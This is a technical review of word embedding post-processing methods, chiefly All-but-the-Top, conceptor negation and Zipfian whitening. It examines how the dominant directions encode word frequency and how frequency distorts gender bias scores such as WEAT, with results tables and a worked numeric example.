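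Almost a third of the total gain comes from one comparison, in which a simple recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, went from 52.76% to 76.07% accuracy on IMDb film reviews. Guessing would give 50%, so the network had barely learned the task with the original GloVe vectors. The convolutional networks, which process short runs of words, gained only 0.3 points on average.

### Why analogies barely change

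To complete "a is to b as c is to", the standard procedure looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with

v(b) − v(a) + v(c)

If each vector is the sum of the mean μ and a centred vector ṽ, this equals

ṽ(b) − ṽ(a) + ṽ(c) + μ

Subtracting v(a) from v(b) cancels μ even without All-but-the-Top. It also cancels components along the dominant directions to the extent that a and b share them. Mu and Viswanath suggest that this explains the small gains. The cancellation is incomplete because v(c) still contributes one copy of μ and its own dominant components.

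Good analogy scores are therefore weak evidence that the processing preserved everything else in the vectors. Scores also fell slightly in some categories of analogy, including the "family" questions, which depend on gender.

### Exceptions

Mu and Viswanath describe the improvements as consistent, but most of their tests include exceptions. GloVe's score on RG65, a word similarity test with 65 pairs, fell from 76.96 to 74.36. Five of the 40 individual sentence similarity scores also declined, mostly by less than a point.

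Some of the declines were larger when they trained skip-gram vectors with more dimensions and set D to a hundredth of that number:

| Dimensions | D | Categorisation test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 | ESSLLI | 68.18 | 56.82 |
| 900 | 9 | AP | 34.76 | 27.46 |
| 1,000 | 10 | Battig | 51.85 | 46.91 |

These declines could mean that deleting eight to ten directions removes useful information, but the scores vary too erratically to be sure. The ESSLLI decline amounts to five of the test's 44 words, and the Battig score rose by almost ten points at 900 dimensions. Word similarity scores continued to improve at these sizes. With 1,000 dimensions, for instance, the score on WordSim-353, a widely used test, rose from 71.5 to 74.78.

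### Can a neural network learn to do this itself?

The first layer of a neural network can multiply word vectors by a matrix and add a constant vector, so it could in principle learn both steps of All-but-the-Top during training. Processing the vectors beforehand would then make little difference.

Mu and Viswanath looked for signs that recurrent networks learn to remove the mean word vector, μ. They added a layer that subtracts a vector b from every word vector, and trained b with the rest of the network, once using the original word vectors and once using the processed ones. If the network learns to remove the mean, the b learned from the original vectors should match the b learned from the processed vectors plus μ.

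The cosine between these two vectors averaged 0.66 over five datasets and three types of recurrent network. That is far above the roughly 0.05 typical of unrelated vectors, so the match is not accidental. It is weaker evidence for Mu and Viswanath's conclusion that the networks process the vectors "nearly exactly" as they propose. The average was 0.83 for word2vec but only 0.49 for GloVe, an angle of about 60 degrees. Cosine also ignores length, so the networks could have subtracted much more or less than the full mean. And two networks trained on the same task might learn similar vectors b for reasons unrelated to μ. Ruling this out would require comparing the vectors b without adding μ.

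The second half of the experiment, on deleting directions, was inconclusive. The extra layer multiplied each word vector by a trained matrix Q instead of subtracting b. If the network had learned the deletion, the Q from the original vectors, combined with the deletion step, should have resembled the Q from the processed vectors. Mu and Viswanath suggest that the result may be unclear because Q has too many adjustable numbers (90,000 for 300-dimensional vectors) or because networks do not learn this step at all.

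If subtracting the mean turns out to be a mistake, a network can compensate by adding a constant vector, but it cannot recover differences between words along a deleted direction.

How much the processing helps may depend on the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues found that All-but-the-Top and conceptor negation gave equivalent results in text classification. They suggest that a network with enough data can adjust to small differences in its input. But the choice of vectors mattered when there were only 600 training dialogues.

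### Softer deletion

Those dialogues were for a program that tracks what a restaurant customer wants. Liu and colleagues measured how often it correctly identified the food, price range and area the customer wanted. They also compared conceptor negation with All-but-the-Top on word similarity and categorisation. They took the similarity scores for the original vectors and All-but-the-Top from Mu and Viswanath.

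| Test | Vectors | Original | All-but-the-Top | Conceptor negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (average of seven tests) | word2vec | 60.7 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (average of seven tests) | GloVe | 59.4 | 61.9 | 65.1 |
| Categorisation of 5,321 words | word2vec | 58.2 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Categorisation of 5,321 words | GloVe | 65.3 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| Dialogue tracking | word2vec | 74.0 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
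| Dialogue tracking | GloVe | 90.3 | 90.8 | 92.4 |

Conceptor negation has the higher average in every row, but All-but-the-Top scores higher on some individual tests. On the MTurk word similarity test, conceptor negation lowered word2vec's score from 68.23 to 66.81, while All-but-the-Top raised it to 69.35. On one set of sentences from machine translations of the European Parliament's proceedings, conceptor negation scored 35.14 with word2vec, compared with 54.32 for All-but-the-Top and 53.15 for the original vectors.

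The large gain for word2vec on the dialogue task comes entirely from food preferences, where All-but-the-Top raised accuracy from 48.6% to 84.7%. Accuracy on price range and area fell slightly.

Liu and colleagues found no noticeable gain from either method with fastText vectors. They suspect that building vectors from pieces of words already weakens the influence of word frequency, but they did not test this.

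### Smaller vectors

All-but-the-Top can also be used to make vectors smaller. In *Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings*, Raunak, Gupta and Metze (2019) applied it to 300-dimensional vectors, kept only the strongest 150 of the remaining principal components, and applied it again. The second application helps because a few directions dominate again after the reduction. They set D to 7 both times, more than twice the rule of thumb, because the variance of their GloVe vectors stood out in seven directions.

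The original GloVe vectors averaged 58.2 over twelve word similarity tests. Keeping only their 150 strongest components, without All-but-the-Top, lowered the average to 47.9. The full procedure, which includes All-but-the-Top, also halved the vectors' size but averaged 60.9, although its vectors did worse than the originals on five of the tests, including SimLex. With fastText vectors, the same procedure lowered the average by 0.5 points.

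Text classification showed a cost. With 200 dimensions left, most scores were close to the originals, but on TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they require, the losses were larger:

| Vectors | Original, 300 dimensions | Reduced to 200 | Reduced to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 68.0 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| word2vec | 83.0 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| fastText | 85.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |

Mu and Viswanath found that processed vectors improved results on TREC with every type of network they tested. This does not necessarily conflict with the result from Raunak and colleagues, who also discarded a third or half of the dimensions and used a simpler classifier, logistic regression, on the average of each question's word vectors. Their classification results do not separate the effect of deleting the strongest directions from that of discarding the weakest.

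### Counting words by how often they occur

Yokoi, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, argue that counting every word once, as All-but-the-Top does, misrepresents language. "The" makes up almost 6% of the words in a large English text, while "isotropy" occurs about three or four times in a hundred million words. They therefore weight each word by its frequency p(w), so that the mean becomes

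μ_p = the sum over w in V of p(w) × v(w)

Zipfian whitening is named after Zipf's law, which describes how unevenly words are distributed. Whitening subtracts the mean from the vectors and then divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. If one direction has a variance of 1.00 and another 0.01, whitening multiplies the first component by 1 and the second by 10. This reduces the dominance of the strongest directions without deleting them, but it can also amplify noise in the weakest. Yokoi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, especially because vectors for rare words are often unreliable.

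The table compares several treatments on STS-B, a sentence similarity benchmark. SIF + CCR is the sentence method of Arora, Liang and Ma.

| Treatment | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 56.98 |
| Subtracting the ordinary mean | 45.17 | 55.85 |
| Subtracting the frequency-weighted mean | 52.25 | 58.84 |
| Ordinary whitening | 52.21 | 56.03 |
| All-but-the-Top, D = 3 | 54.28 | 56.98 |
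| SIF + CCR | 58.70 | 63.04 |
| Zipfian whitening | 66.92 | 66.50 |

Subtracting the ordinary mean lowered both scores by about a point. All of GloVe's improvement from All-but-the-Top must therefore have come from deleting directions, and for word2vec the two steps roughly cancelled out. The steps could also have opposite effects on a gender score, which testing only the complete method would not show.

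Zipfian whitening did best by a wide margin on sentence tasks, partly because it shortens the vectors of frequent words. It subtracts a mean that consists largely of those words, so "the" counts for less and "isotropy" for more in the average that represents a sentence. Cosines between single words ignore vector length, and the advantage disappears there. On WordSim-353, ordinary whitening raised GloVe's score from 78.70 to 82.31, while Zipfian whitening raised it only to 80.90. Yokoi and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the word similarity datasets, which contain a narrow selection of words. WEAT and direct bias also use cosines between single words, so the sentence results are weak evidence of whether frequency weighting would affect them.

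The same study gives little reason to expect that making vectors more isotropic in Mu and Viswanath's sense, which counts each word once, will improve performance on tasks like STS-B. Across original and processed vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, isotropy measured this way had a rank correlation of −0.21 with STS-B scores. A version weighted by word frequency had a correlation of 0.90. If the comparison included vectors after Zipfian whitening, it favours the weighted version, because that method makes vectors isotropic by the weighted measure.

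### Information that some tasks need

Recent work shows most clearly that how useful a dominant direction is depends on the task. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) took word vectors from a modern language model by averaging each word's contextual embeddings over 100 sentences. They computed principal components from 100,000 sentence averages, dropped the first seven of 768, following the rule of thumb, and kept the next 256.

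On a benchmark of 56 English datasets, dropping the seven components raised the average only from 48.8 to 49.9. But when the task was to find a sentence's translation in another language, the scores roughly doubled:

| Languages | Keeping the first components | Dropping them |
|---|---|---|
| English and German | 49.6 | 93.8 |
| English and Chinese | 39.2 | 88.6 |
| English and Japanese | 33.2 | 74.6 |

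The first two components largely separated the languages. This interferes with finding translations because it makes two Japanese sentences look similar regardless of meaning, but a program that identifies the language of a text would need this information. Wada and colleagues add that dropping the first components often harms classification, even though it improves the English average.

In *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification*, Ressel and Gardi (2025) used the average of the word vectors in each job description to predict whether an engineering job pays a low, medium or high salary. Logistic regression on the untreated averages was right 59.16% of the time, and removing dominant directions significantly reduced its accuracy. When they instead kept only the strongest components, most of the accuracy came from the first ten.

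This dataset was small and came from a single competition. Ressel and Gardi also departed from the original method by computing the mean and the directions from the job descriptions, whereas Mu and Viswanath compute them from the vocabulary. The largest differences between job descriptions may well be differences between kinds of jobs, which affect pay, so deleting directions computed from the vocabulary might have done less damage.

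### Does fixed deletion remove the wrong amount?

Khodak and colleagues object that All-but-the-Top is liable to remove too little noise or too much information, and there is evidence for both. Whitening and conceptor negation often improve on All-but-the-Top, which suggests that the two or three deleted directions are not the only ones with too much influence. The salary predictions show that deletion can also remove information a task needs.

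These results do not establish that softer methods are better than deletion. Conceptor negation also differs from All-but-the-Top in how it treats the mean and long vectors, so its better averages may not be due to its softness. It did much worse than All-but-the-Top on the European Parliament sentences. In Bullinaria and Levy's tests, softer weighting had no significant advantage over deletion.

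How useful the processed vectors are depends at least as much on the task as on the method. Removing the directions that separate languages improves translation search, but removing those that separate jobs makes salary prediction worse, so no single D can suit every use. A fair comparison would choose D and the strength of the softer method separately for each task, using data kept apart from the final test. Mu and Viswanath came closest by varying D from 0 to 4 for text classification, but they published only the best result for each case, not how accuracy changed with D.

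## Do the dominant directions carry word frequency, and does frequency distort gender scores?

The case for using All-but-the-Top against gender bias depends on the claims that the dominant directions encode word frequency and that frequency distorts gender scores. There is good evidence for both, but they do not imply that the dominant directions contain gender stereotypes. Removing frequency could make a gender score more accurate while leaving the association between "nurse" and "she" as strong as it was.

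### Evidence that the dominant directions encode frequency

Mu and Viswanath plotted words by their first two principal components and compared each word's position with its frequency. They describe the correlation as geometrically visible and conclude that the leading components encode frequency to a significant degree. They give no correlation coefficient. The plots also cover only two directions, although Mu and Viswanath delete three from word2vec.

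Gong, He and colleagues (2018), in *FRAGE*, found a similar pattern in word2vec vectors trained on Google News and in vectors from a translation program. They called the most frequent 20% of words popular and the rest rare. When they plotted the words along the two strongest directions, popular and rare words lay in different regions. The nearest neighbours of "Peking", a rare word, included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away.

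More than 90% of the neighbours of rare words were also rare, or more than 85% according to the paper's introduction. But 80% of the vocabulary is rare by definition, so neighbours picked at random would be rare about 80% of the time. The plots and the odd neighbours of words like "Peking" are better evidence than either figure.

Frequent words also differ from rare ones in grammar and subject matter, since many frequent words are function words and many rare ones are names or technical terms. When Yokoi and colleagues drew 50 words at random from a vocabulary, the sample included "scintillation", "monocyte" and "visakhapatnam". A direction that separates such words from "the" might encode grammar or subject matter, and correlate with frequency only as a result. The same problem arises with language models. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*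 (2025) reports that a model's word vectors gradually become organized by frequency rank during training, but cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of a word's function.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, solved this problem for static vectors by putting all the words of the English Wikipedia in random order, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its usual neighbours. In the shuffled text, "the" has no grammatical role and "monocyte" no longer appears near other medical terms. They trained skip-gram vectors on the original and shuffled versions and computed the principal components.

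The first two components ordered words by frequency in both the original and the shuffled text, and more clearly in the shuffled text. The result held for four more random shuffles. Frequency alone is therefore enough to produce the pattern. Valentini and colleagues first scaled every vector to length 1, so frequency must affect the vectors' directions and not only their lengths. This means it can also affect gender scores based on cosines.

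However, they computed the components from a sample with 100 words from each frequency range. All-but-the-Top uses the whole vocabulary, where most words are rare. In a similar Wikipedia vocabulary of 222,144 words, more than half occur between 100 and about 316 times, and only 117 occur more than a million times. Sampling each range equally gives those 117 words far more influence, which makes frequency account for more of the variance. The experiment shows that word vectors contain a strong frequency pattern, but it does not measure how much frequency contributes to the directions that All-but-the-Top removes.

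Other research suggests that the leading directions also carry meaning. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified version of word2vec whose training they could solve mathematically. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that this model's principal components match the strongest patterns in a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. This table already corrects for how common each word is. In a model trained on Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that each of the top directions represents a recognisable topic.

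These results may be compatible with the frequency plots, since a direction can separate medical terms from everyday words and also rare words from common ones. But given these results, it is risky to assume that deleting the dominant directions removes only frequency information.

### How training could produce the pattern

Skip-gram training adjusts a word's vector each time the word occurs, so the vectors of frequent words change far more often. Gong and colleagues found that frequent words move about twice as far during training as rare ones. All the vectors start close to the origin, so rare words end up near it and frequent words end up further away.

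This explains why frequency affects a vector's length, but not why it affects the direction. If frequent words all moved in different directions, they would surround the rare words evenly and no single direction would separate the two groups, so something must also push frequent words the same way.

Negative sampling, with *k* random words for each real neighbour, may supply that push. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that training aims for a particular dot product between the vector of a word *w* and the separate vector that represents a neighbour *c*. If the random words are drawn in proportion to their frequency, the target is

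log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The first term is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. In a shuffled text it is about zero for every pair. The second term is the same for all pairs, and with five random words it equals −1.6. Word vectors can reach this negative target by sharing a component that points away from the neighbour vectors. This fits Mimno and Thompson's observation in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* that skip-gram's word vectors lie in a narrow cone pointing away from the neighbour vectors. They also found that the cone's width depends on the ratio of real to random examples.

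Together, these findings suggest how frequency could become a direction. A frequent word receives many updates and moves far along the shared direction, while a rare word stays closer to its random starting point. This fits the shuffled vectors, where frequent words are more similar to one another than rare words are. Valentini and colleagues also measured the similarities between shuffled vectors after each pass over the text. After the first pass, rare words were still relatively similar to one another, probably because they had barely moved. Frequency became more prominent with each further pass.

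word2vec has a step that reduces the imbalance. Mikolov and colleagues skip each occurrence of a word with the probability

1 − √(t / f)

where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold, typically around 0.00001. "The", at almost 6% of English text, would keep only about 1.3% of its occurrences. But for any two words above the threshold, the step only reduces the ratio of their frequencies to its square root. A word that is a hundred times as frequent as another still appears ten times as often in training.

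GloVe needs a different explanation because it does not use negative sampling, and Mimno and Thompson found that the narrow cone is not inherent in related methods. GloVe's formula does allow all word vectors to share a component, because adding the same vector a to every word vector w_i and subtracting a · w̃_j from each neighbour's bias b̃_j leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The word counts therefore do not determine GloVe's mean vector, which must depend partly on the starting values and the course of training.

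### The mean vector in language models

Researchers have explained the origin of the mean vector in most detail for language models, which also have a vector for each word or word piece in their vocabulary. To predict the next word, the model summarises the preceding text in a vector h and computes the dot product of h with each word's vector. Training moves the correct word's vector towards h and each of the others away from h, in proportion to the probability the model gave it.

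Suppose the vocabulary has three words, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Their vectors move by a small constant times 0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h. These movements add up to zero, so the mean vector does not change. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) showed in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that the mean stays fixed in this way at every step of ordinary gradient descent.

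Most language models instead use Adam, an algorithm that enlarges the updates of numbers whose recent updates have been small. Rare words benefit most from this. If Adam multiplied the three movements by 1, 2 and 10, they would become 0.4, −0.6 and −1.0, and their sum would be −1.2. The mean vector would now move away from h. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, gives an exact formula for each coordinate:

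change in the mean = −η × Cov(scaling, update)

Here η is the learning rate, and the covariance is across the vocabulary. Words that have not occurred recently tend to have large scaling factors and updates in the same direction, so the covariance is usually not zero. In a small test with 512 possible outputs, the mean vector moved by 0.66 under Adam and only by rounding error under ordinary gradient descent.

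Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk then trained language models with Coupled Adam, which uses the same scaling for every word. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models with the most training data they used for each:

| | Smallest model, Adam | Smallest model, Coupled Adam | Largest model, Adam | Largest model, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of mean vector relative to average length | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
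| Isotropy (Mu and Viswanath's measure) | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Correlation between vector length and word frequency | −0.66 | 0.77 | −0.52 | 0.69 |

The mean vector almost disappeared in the smallest model, and similarity scores improved in both. But the last row shows that removing the cause of the shared mean did not make word vectors independent of frequency. Frequent words had shorter vectors under Adam and longer ones under Coupled Adam, where the correlation was at least as strong.

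Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, subtracted the mean from a language model's output embeddings after every training step. All-but-the-Top also starts by subtracting the mean, but in a different setting. The subtraction leaves the model's predicted probabilities unchanged because it shifts the scores of all words equally, but it does change the cosines between word embeddings.

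This explanation doesn't apply directly to static vectors. word2vec uses ordinary gradient descent, so Adam cannot be the source of its mean vector. Also, the movements in negative sampling do not cancel out as they do in a language model's output layer. Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe with AdaGrad, an older algorithm that also gives rarely updated parameters larger steps. GloVe could therefore show a similar effect, but Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not test this.

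### Gender scores follow word frequency

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and colleagues tested whether a word's frequency affects its gender score. They scored each word with WEAT's single-word association measure, using eight female terms, such as "she", "woman" and "daughter", as one attribute set and eight male terms as the other. A positive score means the word is more strongly associated with the female terms.

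They first scored the vocabularies of published GloVe and word2vec vectors. In GloVe, roughly the 3,200 most frequent words leaned strongly male on average, and less frequent words leaned female. In word2vec, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male, while less frequent words leaned slightly female.

This could be because writers use common words more often when they write about men. To test this, Valentini and colleagues trained new vectors on Wikipedia and on five shuffled copies of it, and averaged each word's score over the five copies. In a shuffled text, "war" is no more likely to appear near "he" than its frequency implies, so an accurate measure should show no gender associations.

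They compared the vectors with a simpler score based on counts of nearby words:

log [P(x | female terms) / P(x | male terms)]

If "nurse" made up 0.02% of the words near female terms and 0.01% of those near male terms, its score would be log 2, or 0.69. The score would be the same even if male terms were three times as common overall, because the formula uses proportions.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Shuffled Wikipedia |
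|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Frequent words lean male, rare words lean female | Same pattern |
| Skip-gram | Frequent words lean male | Frequent words lean male, rare words lean slightly male |
| Counts of nearby words | Slight male lean at all frequencies | Slight male lean at all frequencies |

Word vectors trained on the shuffled text still had gender scores, even though that text had no gender associations. For both GloVe and skip-gram, the male lean grew with word frequency and became large for words with about 10,000 occurrences or more.

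A shift described as "large" here could be a small change in cosine. Valentini and colleagues divided the average score in each frequency range by the standard deviation of the scores in that range. That standard deviation may be small, because shuffling removes the real differences between words and averaging over five copies reduces the random ones. The experiment shows that the distortion is systematic, but not how large it is compared with real stereotypes.

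It also doesn't show that frequency accounts for the whole pattern in ordinary text. Frequent words could lean male partly because they are frequent and partly because the text associates them with men. The counts of nearby words suggest that the second reason contributes little, since they show no clear trend with frequency in the real Wikipedia. But these counts only include words that appear close together, so they can miss associations that vectors pick up from words with similar neighbours. They are also noisy for rare words.

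Valentini and colleagues suggest that the distortion arises because male terms are usually more frequent than female terms. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times. If frequent words have similar vectors, then "he" will be closer than "she" to other frequent words, regardless of their meaning.

The imbalance varies between word pairs, however, with "female" and "girl" more common than "male" and "boy". "Hers" occurs only 5,706 times, while the rarest male term, "boy", occurs 124,326 times. Each of the eight terms counts equally in the average, so "hers" affects the female side as much as "she" does. The shuffling experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences because it leaves every word's frequency unchanged.

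### Changing the frequency of "he"

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini and colleagues changed a gendered word's frequency. They first measured how similar random pairs of words are at different frequencies. In skip-gram, GloVe and fastText, the average cosine similarity was highest between two frequent words. GloVe also gave fairly high similarities to words of about the same frequency, even if both were rare, and low ones to words of very different frequencies. In shuffled text, similarity still depended on frequency under all 78 combinations of training settings they tried.

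For the gender experiment, they used only "she" and "he", so that any change could be traced to a single word. They randomly deleted Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences were left, and trained new vectors each time. "She" stayed at more than 3 million occurrences. Random deletion makes "he" rarer without systematically changing which words appear near it, so an accurate measure would give roughly the same scores each time. Wang and colleagues did the opposite, doubling the sentences that contain "boy", to motivate Double-Hard Debias.

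Valentini and colleagues scored 4,384 words for which people had rated how masculine or feminine they seem. The effect differed between training methods:

- In skip-gram, frequent words leaned more female as "he" became rarer. Other words changed little.
- In fastText, words of all frequencies leaned more female. When "he" was rare enough, the average score was female in every frequency range.
- In GloVe, frequent words moved towards "she", by then the more frequent of the two, and rare words moved towards "he".

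GloVe's changes were large enough to reverse the order of individual words. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned female, and more strongly than "hostess". "Lioness" could lean male, and more strongly than "wrestler". The shift also affected words that are gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa".

These reversals are partly due to how extreme the changes were. With 10,000 occurrences of "he" left, "she" was about 330 times as frequent, far from the ratio in ordinary text, and the vector for "he" was trained on much less text. At 1 million occurrences, "she" was a little over three times as frequent as "he", roughly the reverse of the original imbalance, so this is a more realistic test. Even so, the direction of the effect is clear, and the experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between frequency and scores because the researchers changed the frequency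 themselves.

Valentini and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time making "she" rarer. Skip-gram and GloVe behaved as expected from the first version, but fastText did not, and they have no explanation for this. They also found similar effects when they measured associations with "African" and "European" or "rich" and "poor", so the problem can affect any comparison between two words of different frequency, not only gender comparisons.

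### Do the dominant directions also contain gender stereotypes?

Frequency and stereotypes need separate tests, as the shuffling experiments show. In embeddings trained on shuffled text, which contains no stereotypes, the leading directions order words by frequency and frequent words appear male. A direction can therefore affect gender scores without encoding anything about how writers describe women and men.

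In ordinary text, the same directions might carry both. If the leading directions represent topics, as Karkada and colleagues found, and writers mention men more often with some topics than others, those directions would also carry gender associations. To check this, researchers would need to compare stereotypically male and female words of the same frequency along each direction. None of the studies described above on the dominant directions or on frequency made this comparison.

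Even if the first two or three directions mostly encode frequency, deleting them might leave enough frequency information in the other directions to distort gender scores, because a cosine depends on all 300 dimensions and frequency may affect many of them. A direct test would apply All-but-the-Top to vectors from a shuffled text and check whether frequent words still lean male. Neither study by Valentini and colleagues tested All-but-the-Top.

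Valentini and colleagues propose balancing word frequencies instead. Researchers could choose male and female terms with similar average frequencies, or duplicate documents before training until the terms are equally common. Both suggestions are for measuring associations in a particular collection of texts, rather than for reducing bias in a language-processing program. They acknowledge that balancing is difficult with long word lists. For example, making "hers" as common as "boy" in their Wikipedia text would require about 22 copies of every sentence containing "hers", and each copy would also raise the counts of the other words in the sentence.

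## When can removing a shared direction change a gender association?

When gender association is measured with dot products, deleting a direction changes the gap between two sets of target words only if the sets differ along that direction and the male and female terms do too. WEAT and direct bias use cosines, which divide the dot product by the vectors' lengths. Deletion can change those lengths, so it can change these scores even when the dot-product gap stays the same.

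### Subtracting the mean

Let a be the average vector of the male terms and b the average vector of the female terms. A word w leans male if its dot product with a is larger than its dot product with b, and the difference is

w · a − w · b = w · g, with g = a − b

Here g is the plain difference, not rescaled to length 1. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proposes a similar measure to replace WEAT, but it rescales the gender direction to length 1 and leaves the word vector's length unchanged.

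All-but-the-Top first subtracts the mean vector μ from every word vector. Both a and b lose μ, so their difference g stays the same. The association of w becomes

(w − μ) · g = w · g − μ · g

Subtracting μ changes every word's dot product with g by the same amount, −μ · g. This shift cancels in the difference between two sets of target words, so the gap along g between their averages, x̄ and ȳ, is still (x̄ − ȳ) · g.

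Centring moves the zero point. If μ · g is 0.2, a word that scored 0.3 now scores 0.1, and a word that scored 0 now scores −0.2. This affects any claim that a single word leans male or female, and the uncentred zero point is not obviously right. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even "male" lies on the female side of zero in the Google News vectors, though less far than "female". They guess that phrases like "male nurse" may be responsible.

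### Removing a direction

Let u be a direction of length 1. Removing it turns the centred vector w − μ into (w − μ) − (u · (w − μ))u, and turns g into g − (u · g)u. Multiplying the two results out gives the new association:

(w − μ) · g − (u · (w − μ))(u · g)

The product on the right is the contribution that u made to the old association. Liu and colleagues describe similarity in the same way, as a sum with one term for each principal component. For the gap between two target sets, μ cancels again:

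new gap = (x̄ − ȳ) · g − (u · (x̄ − ȳ))(u · g)

The subtracted product is the difference between the target sets along u times the difference between the male and female terms along u. If either difference is zero, the gap does not change. Removal shrinks or reverses the gap if the product has the same sign as the gap, and widens it if the signs differ. Principal components are at right angles to one another, so removing D of them subtracts D such products.

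In *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019) write the comparison for any matrix G that one might apply to the vectors. In terms of averages, their expression corresponds to

(x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ GᵀG g

G appears twice because it changes both the target words and the gendered terms, so each direction's contribution to the gap is multiplied by the square of its factor. If conceptor negation keeps 20% of each vector's component along a direction, it keeps only 4% of that direction's contribution to the gap. All-but-the-Top multiplies components by 0 or 1, and squaring leaves these factors unchanged.

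Mu and Viswanath's printed formula leaves an offset along the removed directions, but this offset does not change a dot-product association because g no longer has a component in those directions.

### A worked example

Suppose word vectors have only three coordinates, which stand for frequency, gender and topic:

| Word | Frequency | Gender | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| she | 2 | −1 | 0 |
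| programmer | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| homemaker | −1 | −0.4 | 1 |

The numbers are invented. The mean of the whole vocabulary is zero, so centring changes nothing, and the direction to remove is the frequency axis. "She" is less frequent than "he", as in the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues used.

Subtracting "she" from "he" gives g = (1, 2, 0). The association of "programmer" is 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8, and that of "homemaker" is −1.8, so the gap is 3.6. Removing the frequency axis sets the first coordinate of every vector to zero. The associations become 0.8 and −0.8, and the gap falls to 1.6. The formula gives the same result, since the two occupations differ by 2 along the frequency axis and the two pronouns by 1, so removal subtracts 2 × 1 = 2 from the gap.

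More than half of the original gap arose because "programmer" and "he" are both relatively frequent words. The remaining 1.6 comes from the gender coordinate, which removing the shared direction does not change.

If "she" were as frequent as "he", its vector would be (3, −1, 0) and g would be (0, 2, 0). The gap would be 1.6 both before and after removal. The two occupations would still differ in frequency, but that difference would no longer bring either of them closer to one of the pronouns.

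With the original, rarer "she", a word like "water" (1, 0, 1) starts with a male association of 1 even though it has no gender component. Removal correctly reduces this association to 0. If, with the same "she", "homemaker" were the more frequent occupation and the two occupations' frequency coordinates were swapped, "programmer" would start at −0.2 and "homemaker" at 0.2. Frequency would hide the stereotype and slightly reverse it. Removal would reveal the full gap of 1.6, so a larger score afterwards does not mean that removal has added a stereotype.

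### The effect of cosine

Removing a direction shortens the vectors, which changes the lengths that cosine divides by. In the version with equally frequent pronouns, "he" and "she" both have length 3.16 and "programmer" has length 1.47. The WEAT association of "programmer" is the difference between its two cosines:

3.4 / (1.47 × 3.16) − 2.6 / (1.47 × 3.16) ≈ 0.17

After removal, the pronouns have length 1 and "programmer" has length 1.08. The association is now

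0.4 / 1.08 − (−0.4 / 1.08) ≈ 0.74

The score has more than quadrupled, although the gender coordinate of "programmer" is 0.4 in both cases and the dot-product gap has not moved.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, rewrite WEAT's single-word association in a way that explains the increase:

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

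Here â and b̂ are the averages of the male and female vectors after rescaling each vector to length 1. In the example, "he" and "she" share a large frequency coordinate that makes them point in similar directions, so ‖â − b̂‖ is only 0.63. After that coordinate is removed, they point in opposite directions and ‖â − b̂‖ rises to 2, the largest possible value. The other factor rises less, from 0.27 to 0.37, because "programmer" also loses its frequency coordinate.

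Direct bias, |cos(w, g)|, depends only on the angle between w and g, so it can change differently from WEAT. The table shows three measures for "programmer", with g recomputed after removal. Both versions of the example have the same values after removal because they differed only in the frequency of "she".

| Measure | Before, "she" rarer | Before, equally frequent | After, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
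| Dot-product association | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Direct bias | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| WEAT association | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

When "she" is rarer, removing the shared direction lowers direct bias by a third but triples the WEAT association. Removal can also lower a WEAT association, as it does for "water", whose association falls from 0.04 to 0.

Direct bias and WEAT scores also diverge in real vectors when researchers remove directions estimated from gendered word pairs. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that removing the first such direction brought direct bias close to zero, while removing more directions made WEAT scores rise and fall irregularly.

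Centring has a similar effect on cosines. If all vectors have average length and μ is at right angles to the rest of each vector, subtracting μ multiplies every WEAT association by

1 / (1 − r²)

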